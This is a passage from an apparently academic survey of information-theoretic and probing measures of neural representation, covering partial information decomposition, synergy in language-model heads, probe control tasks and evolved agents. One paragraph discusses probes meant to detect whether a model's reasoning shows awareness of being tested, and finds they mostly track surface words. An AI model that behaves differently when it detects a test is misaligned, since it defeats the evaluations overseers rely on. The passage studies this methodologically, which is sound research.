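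They also trained a larger network ten times on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. C stayed level for about ten passes, then fell almost to 1 in both five-unit layers they analysed, and was lower in the later one. The network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 69% of new ones, so a simple code for the label doesn't guarantee that a network generalises well.

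The decrease in C from layer to layer is less certain than its decrease during training. When Ehrlich and colleagues applied a different information measure, developed by Kyle Reing and colleagues, to the MNIST network, it decreased only early in training and did not decrease from layer to layer. An estimate of the number of dimensions in each layer's activity did not follow the order of the layers either. Ehrlich and colleagues see C's orderly results as a point in its favour, because they expect networks to encode relevant information more simply as they process it. But if we choose a measure because it shows what we expect, we can't treat its results as independent support for that expectation.

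### Layers with more than five units

Ehrlich and colleagues chose layers of five units because the number of pieces grows extremely fast:

| Units | Pieces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
| 6 | about 7.8 million |
| 8 | more than 5 × 10²² |

For larger layers, they combine units into groups and treat each group as if it were a single unit. If every group contains d units, they derive these limits:

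C(groups) ≤ C(units) ≤ d · C(groups)

If we can read a piece of information from k units, we can read it from at most k groups, because k units belong to at most k groups. If we can read it from k groups, the d·k units in those groups are enough. When Ehrlich and colleagues divided a ten-unit layer into five pairs, the complexity of the pairs fell over training much as it had in the narrow layers. A value of 1.2 for pairs would place the true complexity between 1.2 and 2.4. For a thousand units in five groups of 200, the same value would place it between 1.2 and 240, a range too wide to be informative.

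The proof also has a gap. It gets from single pieces to the average by multiplying each inequality by the amount of information in the piece, which is valid only if no piece is negative. The paper's redundancy measure can produce negative pieces, and does for XOR. The limits may still hold in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee them for this measure.

An alternative is to pick a few units at random. Ehrlich and colleagues did this with 26 random choices of five units from the same layer, and C again fell over training, though it varied more. But a sampled value sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the complexity of the whole layer. Suppose that the target is the XOR of units 1 and 2, and that unit 3 is a copy of the target. The true complexity is 1, but in a sample of only units 1 and 2 the information would appear synergistic. If the target instead required units 1, 2 and 3 together,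 the same sample would contain no information about the target.

### Rival definitions of redundancy

Every value of C so far depends on how we define redundancy, and there are many definitions to choose from. One that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014 starts from unique information. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, state it compactly. They consider every joint distribution that preserves each unit's own relation to the target, and take the smallest value of I(T;A|B) among them as the information unique to A. For the dot, the position determines both units, so there is only one such distribution, and its value is 1 bit. The three definitions give these results for A and B:

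| Definition of redundancy | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Makkeh and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.21 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row looks wrong because A gives the side and B gives the height, and neither tells us anything about the other. Williams and Beer's formula counts A and B as redundant because they provide the same amount of information about each position, even though it isn't the same information. The formula gives the same result for E and F, so it fails to separate the two codes we started with. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) also argues that their formula does not fully capture the concept of redundancy.

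The definition in the last row is closest to intuition, but Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that it can't be extended to layers with more units within Williams and Beer's scheme without making some pieces negative. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) offers another measure, which gives XOR the full 1 bit of synergy that most people would expect.

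No definition of partial information decomposition can have all the properties we might want. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that three of them conflict: the pieces of information can't be negative; relabelling the units or the target makes no difference; and information about a compound target equals the information about its first part plus the information about its second part given the first. Ordinary mutual information has all three properties.

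The dot example shows the conflict. We can specify the dot's position by its side and its diagonal, where the diagonal is defined by whether A and B are in the same state. If we start with the side, A and B share no information about it, because B carries none. Once we know the side, A gives no further information about the diagonal, so they share none there either, and the total redundancy is 0. If we start with the diagonal, neither unit alone carries information about it, so they share none. But once we know the diagonal, either unit is enough to determine the side, so they share 1 bit, and the total redundancy is 1 bit for the same position.

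No definition can therefore meet every requirement, and Makkeh and colleagues drop the requirement that the pieces are never negative. A further difficulty arises with three or more units. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reports that two such systems can have identical pieces, under its axioms, but different total information.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, reply that no definition is best for every purpose. They note that many definitions agree in practical cases, and advise researchers to choose one that suits the problem and check whether their conclusions hold under others. This is sensible advice, but Ehrlich and colleagues tested C with only one definition. Their finding that C falls during training may well hold under others. Particular values of C are less trustworthy, since even the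 two-unit code for the dot can score anywhere from 1 to 1.5 depending on the definition.

### Averages that avoid the choice

Another reply is to calculate only what all the definitions agree on. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, derive two such averages. The degree of redundancy is the number of single units that can each provide a typical piece of information, and the degree of vulnerability is the number of units that a typical piece can't do without:

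r̄ = Σᵢ I(Sᵢ;T) / I(S;T)

v̄ = Σᵢ I(Sᵢ;T | all other units) / I(S;T)

Three copies of the target have r̄ = 3 and v̄ = 0, because each unit alone provides all the information and none is essential. The three-way version of XOR has r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 3. Information that any two of three units provide together, but no single unit provides, counts as 0 towards both averages, so the two are not simply opposites. Both can be calculated for large layers, and Gutknecht and colleagues applied them to layers with up to 2,048 units.

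They also trained ten networks of the same general design as those of Ehrlich and colleagues on MNIST. By the end of training, redundancy about the label had risen and vulnerability had fallen, so the networks were moving towards holding several copies of the information. C does not show this change, because it is 1 whether a single unit holds the information or every unit has a copy.

Gutknecht and colleagues then tested whether vulnerability predicts how much accuracy the network loses when one unit is set to zero. Zeroing units that contributed more to v̄ tended to cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across the three layers. They also trained networks in which a randomly chosen unit of one layer was silent on every pass. This reduced that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold. Removing one of its units then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with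 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks.

These are interventions, so they are evidence that the networks use the information, not just that it is present. But a unit with no vulnerability can still matter. The other units may contain all the information it carried, while the later layers depend on that unit and can't use the copies instead because their weights are fixed.

The averages avoid the dispute over definitions because they use only ordinary mutual information, but they therefore have the same limits. A and B have r̄ = 1 and v̄ = 1, and so do E and F, so the averages can't distinguish the two pairs. Gutknecht and colleagues acknowledge this problem with a similar example and suggest also calculating the averages for selected groups of units. That works for their example, where one pair of units is synergistic and another is redundant, but it can't help with E and F because the same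 two units are both synergistic and redundant.

### A synergistic core in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied a related decomposition to much larger networks. Their units were attention heads, the components of a language model that bring in information from earlier words, and, in one model, experts, which are blocks that the model uses selectively. They gave each model prompts ranging from grammar corrections to creative writing and let it generate 100 tokens (pieces of text). For every token, they recorded the overall magnitude of each head's output as a single number. They measured redundancy and synergy for every pair of heads, and ranked each head by how much synergy exceeded redundancy in the pairs that included it.

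Heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic interactions, while those in the early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core, after a similar finding in the human brain. The core appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Pythia-1B, whose developers published versions from different stages of training, had no such core at first and developed one gradually.

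To test whether the core matters, they switched off heads in order of synergy. This changed the model's next-token predictions more than switching off heads in random order. They also tested the models on mathematics problems with noise added to a quarter of the heads. Accuracy fell most when the noise was added to the most synergistic heads and least when it was added to the most redundant ones.

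They also trained only half of the heads in a small math model. They did five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, training the most synergistic half gave better results than training the most redundant half or a random half. When the model learned from worked examples instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

The interventions show that these heads are important, but it is less clear that synergy is the reason. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas the random sets came from the whole model. Any other property that makes middle layers important would produce the same result. A better control would compare more and less synergistic heads within the same layer.

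The measurements also cover only pairs, so, as Riedl and Rosas point out, claims about the core concern only synergy between two components. If three heads together hold information that no two of them provide, every pair will appear to contain none of it. Two heads may also look synergistic when a third head holds the same information by itself, which is the problem Ehrlich and colleagues found with sampling. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's formula for redundancy, while Riedl and Rosas say that the study used the smaller of the two units' total mutual informations.

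The most important difference from the MNIST experiments is the target. Ehrlich and colleagues measured information about the correct label, whereas Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured how well the current activity of two heads predicts their activity at the next token. A pair can be highly synergistic in this sense without carrying any information about the answer. Their results therefore describe how components of a language model interact over time, but not how those components share the information the task requires. They also reduced each head's output to its magnitude, which discards the output's direction, and the direction could contain most of what the head represents.

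## What recording and decoding can show

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues related the activity of a network's components to their own later activity. Experimenters who record from a brain more often relate its activity to something outside the brain, such as the direction in which dots move across a screen. They may find that a neuron fires more for one direction than another, or that a trained computer program can identify the direction from the activity of many neurons. Both results are evidence that the activity carries information about the direction. Neither shows what else the activity depends on or how hard the information is to extract.

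### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Pohl and colleagues describe such results with measures that involve a recorded response r, a feature of interest s, and any other features n. One is sensitivity, I(s;r)/H(s), which we have already used for the dot on the screen. Specificity divides the same mutual information by the entropy of the response:

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Unit A indicates whether the dot is on the left. This gives 1 bit about the dot's position, half of the information needed to specify it, so A's sensitivity to position is 0.5. A is on half of the time, so its own entropy is also 1 bit and its specificity is 1, which means that we can predict A's state exactly from the dot's position.

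Suppose that A had four levels instead of two, with a second binary digit unrelated to the dot's position. Its sensitivity would still be 0.5, but its entropy would be 2 bits and its specificity would fall to 0.5. Specificity doesn't tell us where the extra variation comes from. It could be noise, or it could follow another feature, such as the dot's colour. A third measure separates these cases:

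invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

H(r|s) is the variability that remains in the response once we know the feature of interest, and I(n;r|s) is the part of it that the other features account for. A's invariance to colour is 1 if the second digit is noise and 0 if it follows the colour. The formula is undefined for the original two-level A, because H(r|s) is zero once we know the position, though it would be natural to call that unit invariant too.

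Sensitivity and specificity also have conditional forms, which hold the other features fixed:

conditional sensitivity = I(s;r|n) / H(s|n)

conditional specificity = I(s;r|n) / H(r|n)

These measures all depend on the stimuli as well as the brain. If the dot appeared only in the two upper quarters, A's sensitivity to position would rise from 0.5 to 1 without any change in A.

Invariance also depends on which aspect of the response we consider. Pohl and colleagues report that single neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to a pattern's contrast as well as its orientation, yet researchers can decode the orientation from the population at any contrast. For example, if two neurons fire 40 and 20 times a second for a tilted line at full contrast, and 20 and 10 times a second at half contrast, the ratio of their firing rates is 2 in both cases. The pair's activity is not invariant, since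 their total firing rate changes with contrast, but a later stage that used only the ratio would receive an invariant signal.

### Ripeness or colour

Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while researchers look for brain activity that represents ripeness. In the variety they use, ripe apples tend to be red and unripe ones green. If the researchers leave colour out of the analysis, they may mistake a response to colour for a response to ripeness.

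Suppose half the apples are ripe, nine tenths of the ripe ones are red, and nine tenths of the unripe ones are green. One unit is on for every red apple and no others. Another responds to ripeness itself but gives the wrong response to a random tenth of the apples.

| | Colour unit | Ripeness unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Specificity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Sensitivity to ripeness, given colour | 0 | 0.45 |
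| Invariance to colour | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are identical, so the researchers could not distinguish the units using data on ripeness alone, however much they collected. They can calculate the third row only because a few ripe apples are green and a few unripe ones are red. If colour and ripeness always went together in these apples, the researchers would need to test another variety. Even then, they would have ruled out only colour. The ripeness unit might be responding to softness, smell or another property they haven't considered.

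The same problem arises in research on numerosity, the number of things in a collection. Neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys change their firing with the number of items on a screen. But more dots of the same size also cover a larger area, so experimenters vary number, item size and spacing as independently as they can. Some studies found that the parietal response did not depend on low-level visual features or on whether the items were seen or heard. In others, the number that a patch of human cortex responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items, or overlapping areas responded both to a number and to the size of the printed numeral. These areas might therefore represent a mixture of numerical and spatial size.

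Pohl and colleagues suggest that both sets of results could be right. The population may carry number mixed with related quantities, and later stages can extract number alone when a task requires it. This would be partial coverage, since the neurons would represent number specifically in some tasks and a mixed quantity in the rest.

### Why later stages seem to know more

Neuroscientists say that the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, represents objects better than the early visual areas do. Information theory seems to forbid this. If everything that a later response r₂ receives about the stimulus s has passed through an earlier response r₁, then:

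I(s;r₂) ≤ I(s;r₁)

By the data processing inequality, later stages of processing can lose information about the stimulus but can't add to it. This applies only if the later stage gets all its information about the stimulus through the earlier one. That condition can fail for two particular brain areas, because signals may reach the later one by another route, but it always holds for the eye as a whole, because everything the brain learns from a picture has to pass through the eye.

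The form of the information improves between early visual areas and the inferior temporal cortex. Researchers can already recover an object's category from early visual areas with a sophisticated enough decoder, but populations of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex are much more specific to the category and invariant to details such as the object's orientation.

A small two-layer network illustrates the difference. The first layer has two independent on-off units. The target is whether exactly one of them is on, and the second layer has a single unit that turns on when that is true.

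| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the target | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Sensitivity to the target | 1 | 1 |
| Specificity to the target | 0.5 | 1 |

The second layer adds no information, but it lets a later unit decode the target from a single connection. A unit that only compares a weighted sum of first-layer signals with a threshold could not decode the target reliably.

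Mutual information is therefore a poor measure of what a network achieves. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that we could give every possible sentence its own number. The number would carry as much information about the sentence's grammar as a language model's activations, if both identify the sentence. But the grammar would be almost impossible to work out from the number.

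### How a probe works

Researchers usually estimate sensitivity with a decoder, which people who study artificial networks call a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, sets out the components. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and collect inputs with the correct labels.
2. Run the trained network on these inputs without changing it, and record the activations in one layer.
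3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, using some of the inputs.
4. Test the probe on the remaining inputs.

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe works like one extra logistic unit, whose output is the probability of a yes. Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the network's.

We can turn the result into an estimate of sensitivity. If the probe gives probability p to the correct answer, its loss on that input is −log₂ p bits. Pohl and colleagues replace the uncertainty that remains about the feature with the average loss L on new inputs:

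estimated sensitivity = (H(s) − L) / H(s)

A good probe that reads unit A gives probability 0.5 to each of the two possible positions of the dot, so L is 1 bit and the estimate is 0.5, which is correct. A badly trained probe might give those positions 0.4 each and the two impossible positions 0.1 each, making L 1.32 bits and the estimate only 0.34. With enough test data, such estimates are lower limits. A score reliably above chance shows that the information is present, but a low score may result from a poor probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* notes that a linear probe may fail only because the information is in a form it can't read.

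Comparisons between features are even less reliable. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on wav2vec2, a speech model. The probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The higher accuracy doesn't show that speaker identity plays a larger role in the model, because the tasks differ in labels and difficulty, and a small, easily decoded part of the activity could be enough to identify the speaker.

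### When the probe does the work

A probe can also score well on a property that the network has done nothing to extract. If a layer's activations identify every input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any property of the inputs. The high score then reflects the probe's computation more than the network's.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assigned each word in a sentence to one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control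 task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes label parts of speech almost equally well, but the largest one can learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, did little to fix this, but shrinking the hidden layer helped. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

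Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on its first and barely more than the 96.3% it reached on an untrained network. Its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, but 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words, most of which have one usual part of speech.

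They assume that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its own probe scored 74% on a similar control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right. A random label depends only on the word, and the activations usually identify the word, so they carry information about the label. Selectivity compares how easily a probe can extract grammar with how easily it can extract the word's identity. This comparison is useful if we suspect that the probe relies on the word's identity, but it does not isolate the probe's own contribution.

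### Usable information

Belinkov describes opposite responses to these problems, with some researchers recommending simple probes and others arguing that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information present. The disagreement is largely explained by two purposes that Pohl and colleagues distinguish. A decoder used to measure a statistical relation should be as flexible as the data allow, while one used to model how the brain reads the information should match the abilities of whatever part of the brain reads it. Many researchers choose a linear decoder for the second purpose because a single neuron could plausibly perform the same computation.

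Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the reader part of the definition. Let V be the set of functions that the reader is able to use, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a property Y, for a reader who sees the activations R, is the smallest average loss that any of these functions can achieve:

H_V(Y|R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y|R)]

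Usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without the activations:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the first layer of the two-layer network has 0 bits of usable information about the target and the second has 1 bit. The best linear probe on the first layer gives each answer a probability of one half. So computation can create usable information, even though it can't create information about the stimulus.

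The formula has an arrow because usable information can differ between the two directions. For example, it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but hard to recover them from their product. The primes and their product determine each other, and their mutual information is the same in both directions, but a reader with limited computing power can predict only the product from the primes.

The definition doesn't tell us which set of functions V to choose. A linear probe's success shows that a single neuron or unit could read the property, but not that one does. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and don't claim that any one set is correct.

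### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often judge a probe's score by subtracting the score of a probe on something simpler, such as the word without its sentence. This can hide what the network contributes. Suppose the baseline is unit A, which gives the dot's side, and the layer we are studying contains only unit B, which gives its height. Separate probes extract 1 bit about the dot's position from each, so the difference is zero.

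Conditional probing instead gives the baseline to both probes. Hewitt and colleagues train one on the baseline B together with the layer's activations R, and one on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The difference between their scores estimates:

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

In the dot example, the layer adds 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The unit that responds to the colour of apples adds 0 bits when colour is the baseline. Conditional probing is therefore a practical method related to conditional sensitivity. The two can give different results, because conditional probing also counts information that the baseline already contains in a form the probe can't read, if the layer rearranges it into a form the probe can read. If the first layer of the two-layer network is the baseline, the second layer adds 1 bit of usable information about the target but no mutual information.

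Hewitt and colleagues measured how much information ELMo's layers held about parts of speech beyond what the bare word provides. The usual method, subtracting the baseline score, gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the bare word already provides. In RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers, information about parts of speech appeared to decay in the later layers when measured by the usual method. Conditional probing showed that the part supplied by context lasted much deeper into the network. For sentiment and for the names of people and places, both methods gave the same pattern across layers.

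Shen and colleagues handle correlated features by reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe reconstructs the activations from a list of features, such as the speaker, the speech sound and the grammar. They then remove one feature at a time and measure how much less of the variance in the activations the remaining features explain. This puts the features on a common scale, and it is closer to specificity than to sensitivity because it shows how much of the response a feature accounts for. They found that grammar and word meaning each explained some variance that the other did not. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational, and a feature can account for much of the activity without affecting what the network does.

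### Probing standards in 2026

Probing still has no single standard protocol. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's standards as still evolving. They treat control tasks, probe complexity and tests of causal effects as separate issues. Recent experiments are a better guide to what careful researchers now do.

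Held-out examples and shuffled labels guard against chance fits, which are a serious danger when there are more activations than examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used 8,192 activations to predict how a model would respond to 100 prompts that set values against each other. A probe of that size will fit 100 examples perfectly whether or not the activations contain any relevant information. The study therefore scored the probe only on prompts left out of its training, and chose the probe's settings without using those prompts. It then shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure 200 times for each layer, to see how high a score meaningless labels would produce.

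Researchers also design control tasks around the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the true labels within each position. All 50 main probes did better than the second control, so they had learned something about the states besides their position.

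In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes that tracked whether a sequence had an odd or even count were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes trained on labels from other sequences were between 49.8% and 50.2% accurate. Such a clear difference is easier to get in small networks with exactly defined tasks than in language models, where the property of interest usually occurs alongside other properties.

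Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained a probe on the activations of Qwen3-32B, a language model, to recognise sentences in which its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. The probe was 95.1% accurate. A simple classifier that only counts words reached 96.5% on the same sentences, relying mostly on words such as "test" and "hypothetical" (*PRISM*, 2026). The probe could have reached its accuracy by detecting such words, so that accuracy is not evidence of a further awareness inside the model.

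Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a similar problem in probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. The probes mostly tracked the format of benchmark questions. In both cases, researchers had found a correlate of the property they were looking for. Neither result shows that the models lack the awareness in question. A natural next step would be conditional probing, with the word counts or the format as the baseline, to test whether the activations add any information beyond it.

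### Defining representation by what we can read out

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose that decoding should define representation instead of merely providing evidence of it. Let π be a readout, any procedure that turns a pattern of activity h into a signal s. Then:

h represents s if and only if π(h) = s

The cause of the activity does not affect what it represents. Many patterns can represent the same thing, and a pattern misrepresents when the readout differs from the truth. If someone sees a rope but reports a snake, and the readout π is that report, then the activity in their visual cortex misrepresents the rope as a snake. This definition improves on mutual information, which does not change when a signal is systematically reversed. It also covers dreams, since a decoder trained on waking activity can produce "dog" from a sleeping person's activity.

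To show how many patterns can represent one input, Onoo and colleagues recorded a network's activations for an image and added noise to them. They then searched for an image whose activations were as close as possible to the noisy ones. They measured the change by correlation distance, which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for uncorrelated ones. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they could move the activations by 0.7 and still recover an image within 0.1 of the original. BERT and one other language model gave similar results in their lower layers, but recovery from GPT-2 was less accurate.

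A layer with many more units than it needs can tolerate this much noise because most of the noisy patterns are still closer to the original pattern than to any other image's. VGG19 tolerated more noise for images it classified correctly than for those it got wrong, though the comparison used only eight of each.

These experiments establish that the information is robustly present, but not that the networks use it, because the readout is a search algorithm that the researchers run from outside. Onoo and colleagues explicitly allow arbitrary readouts, so by their definition even the two units with no outgoing connections represent the dot's position. The requirement that a readout be capable of representing anything is also very weak. The readout only has to be correct on two inputs with different true signals, so a decoder that was right about one dog and one cat and wrong about every other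 animal would qualify.

A defender could restrict π to readouts that the system itself carries out, as in the example of the rope. Information that affected nothing would then no longer count. But representation would then depend on which later processes read this activity and how, which decoding can't establish. For instance, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could often decode relations between general and specific concepts from Qwen3 14B, but the directions it found had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

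When used as the readout, the person's report also does not show where a mistake arose. If the visual cortex registered the rope correctly and the mistake arose in a later area, the report would still be "snake", and the definition would attribute the error to the visual cortex. To locate the mistake, an experimenter would have to change the activity in the visual cortex and see whether the report changed with it.

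## Small simulated networks in which every variable is known

Experimenters can record only a sample of the neurons in a living brain, and can seldom change exactly the ones they want. With a small simulated network in a simulated world, they can log the state of the world, the sensors and every unit at every moment, then silence any unit and run the same situation again. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2023) adds that such experiments are safe and raise no ethical difficulty. They are also easy to repeat from the beginning, so researchers can evolve 200 networks from different starting points to see whether a result is typical of the task or peculiar to one network.

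### Information beyond the sensors

Lars Marstaller, Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami used this access to define and measure representation in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*. They wanted to separate an internal model of the world from a mere image of it. A digital camera holds a detailed picture of the scene in front of it, but the picture only copies what reaches its sensor. They therefore count only the information that the internal states M carry about the environment E beyond what the sensors S already show:

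R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

This is conditional mutual information, with the sensors as the known variable. In a camera, S completely determines M, so M can't remove any uncertainty that S leaves, and R is zero.

Suppose a block moves around a circular track with eight places. It moves one place per step, either always clockwise or always anticlockwise. Its place and direction together have an entropy of 4 bits. The sensors show the current place, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the direction.

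| What the internal state holds | I(E;M) | R |
|---|---|---|
| The current place | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| The previous place | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| The direction | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The second row shows a gap in the argument about the camera. A video recorder that keeps the previous frame has an R of 1 bit, because the two frames together determine the direction, even if nothing in the recorder compares them. Conditioning on the sensors excludes devices without memory, but not devices that merely store their input.

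Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, mention a popular description of R as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed". This doesn't fit the second row either, because the previous place is informative about the direction only when combined with the current sensor readings.

### Catching and avoiding blocks

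Marstaller and colleagues measured R in simulated agents that lived on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges were joined. Blocks fell diagonally, one at a time, over 20 steps, and the agent could move one square sideways at each step. It had to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. Its four upward-facing sensors had a two-square blind spot in the middle, so five of the eight possible sensor readings could come from a small block, a large block or no block. To succeed, an agent had to compare readings from at least two moments.

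The simulated world had 1,600 possible states, which the researchers reduced to four yes-or-no features:

- whether any sensor is active
- whether the block is to the agent's left or right
- whether the block is small or large
- whether the block is moving left or right

The sensors always determine the first feature, so it can't contribute to R when all the variables are measured at the same moment. R then effectively covers only the other three features.

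Each agent had one of two kinds of network, both with four sensor units, ten hidden units and two motor units. In the artificial neural networks, units had activations between −1 and 1. In the other kind, called Markov brains, units were either on or off and were connected by logic gates. A gate might, for example, switch a unit on when exactly one of two others was on. Evolution could change the wiring in both kinds. There were 200 runs for each kind, and each run began with 100 random networks and lasted 10,000 generations. In every generation, the program tested each network on all 80 combinations of starting place, size and direction, copied the more successful networks more often, and introduced random mutations.

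Average fitness and average R rose over the generations in both kinds of network. By the end, 18 of the 200 Markov brains played perfectly, while the best neural network made 77 of its 80 decisions correctly. Markov brains with a higher R also tended to be fitter, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which could easily have arisen by chance.

The movements of the Markov brains also became easier to predict from the sensor readings one step earlier at first, and then harder. The later change suggests that internal states increasingly guided the movements, although it doesn't show that the information counted in R was responsible.

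### What the missing correlation means

Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R increases with fitness whichever kind of network they use. This is true of the averages over time, but two quantities can both grow over 10,000 generations without being closely related. Comparing the final networks of different runs is a better test, and in that comparison the neural networks showed no relationship between R and fitness. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that it is hard to store information about the world in the units of a neural network, whereas memories form easily in logic gates.

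The measurement may also be to blame. To calculate R, the researchers recorded each hidden activation as just positive or negative, which can only lose information. If a network stored the block's direction as the difference between an activation of 0.3 and one of 0.8, they would have missed it, because both are positive. Their argument that the rounding introduces no bias holds only when the divisions are very fine.

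But Marstaller and colleagues had previously found that R also failed to follow fitness in networks with fixed layers, staying roughly constant as fitness improved. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) recalls this result and suggests that in recurrent networks, feedback probably preserves some information about the past from the start, but evolution still has to find a use for it. If so, the networks can start using this information without any change in R.

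Schossau and colleagues accept that R need not correlate with fitness. An agent may represent an approaching threat and fail to respond, or do well just by reacting to its sensors. If R only measures stored information, the null result doesn't count against it. But Marstaller and colleagues also presented the correlation with fitness as evidence that R reflects a functional purpose, and that evidence is missing for the neural networks.

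Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, objects that R doesn't show whether the information plays any causal role, and that an outside observer has to choose the features used to calculate R. This choice matters because adding a feature can raise R but never lower it. A network that tracked how many steps remained before the block landed might score close to zero on the features above. Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that their list reflects their own view of what is important. A network with a low R therefore holds little extra information about the chosen features, but may hold more about other parts of its world.

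Albantakis also notes that networks with ten hidden units reached an R of only about 0.6 bits, and two hidden units were enough for perfect play in an easier version of the task. She infers that these agents need little information about the features beyond what their sensors provide. However, an R calculated over the whole fall includes the early steps, when the agent hasn't yet seen enough of the block to classify it. The agent could hold a full bit when it decides and still have a low average.

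In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) looked separately at the last quarter of each fall. Markov brains held more information about the block then, but even perfect players lacked full information about many of its features. In the simplest of the three brains they describe, one memory unit controlled the motors by this stage. It held only the direction the agent should move, and nothing in the network still recorded the block's size. Other agents may store information in their own position, by standing where only certain blocks will set off a sensor. R does not count information that an agent can read off its sensors in this way.

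Albantakis's alternative begins with what a state does inside the network. Effect information measures how much the state narrows down what the network can do next, compared with what the network could do if its inputs were random. A unit with no outgoing connections has no effect information, however closely it follows the block. The measure therefore excludes information the network doesn't use, but it doesn't identify what a unit represents. We can know that a unit switches on the left motor without knowing whether it stands for a small block or for one moving left. To find out, we still have to relate the unit to the outside world.

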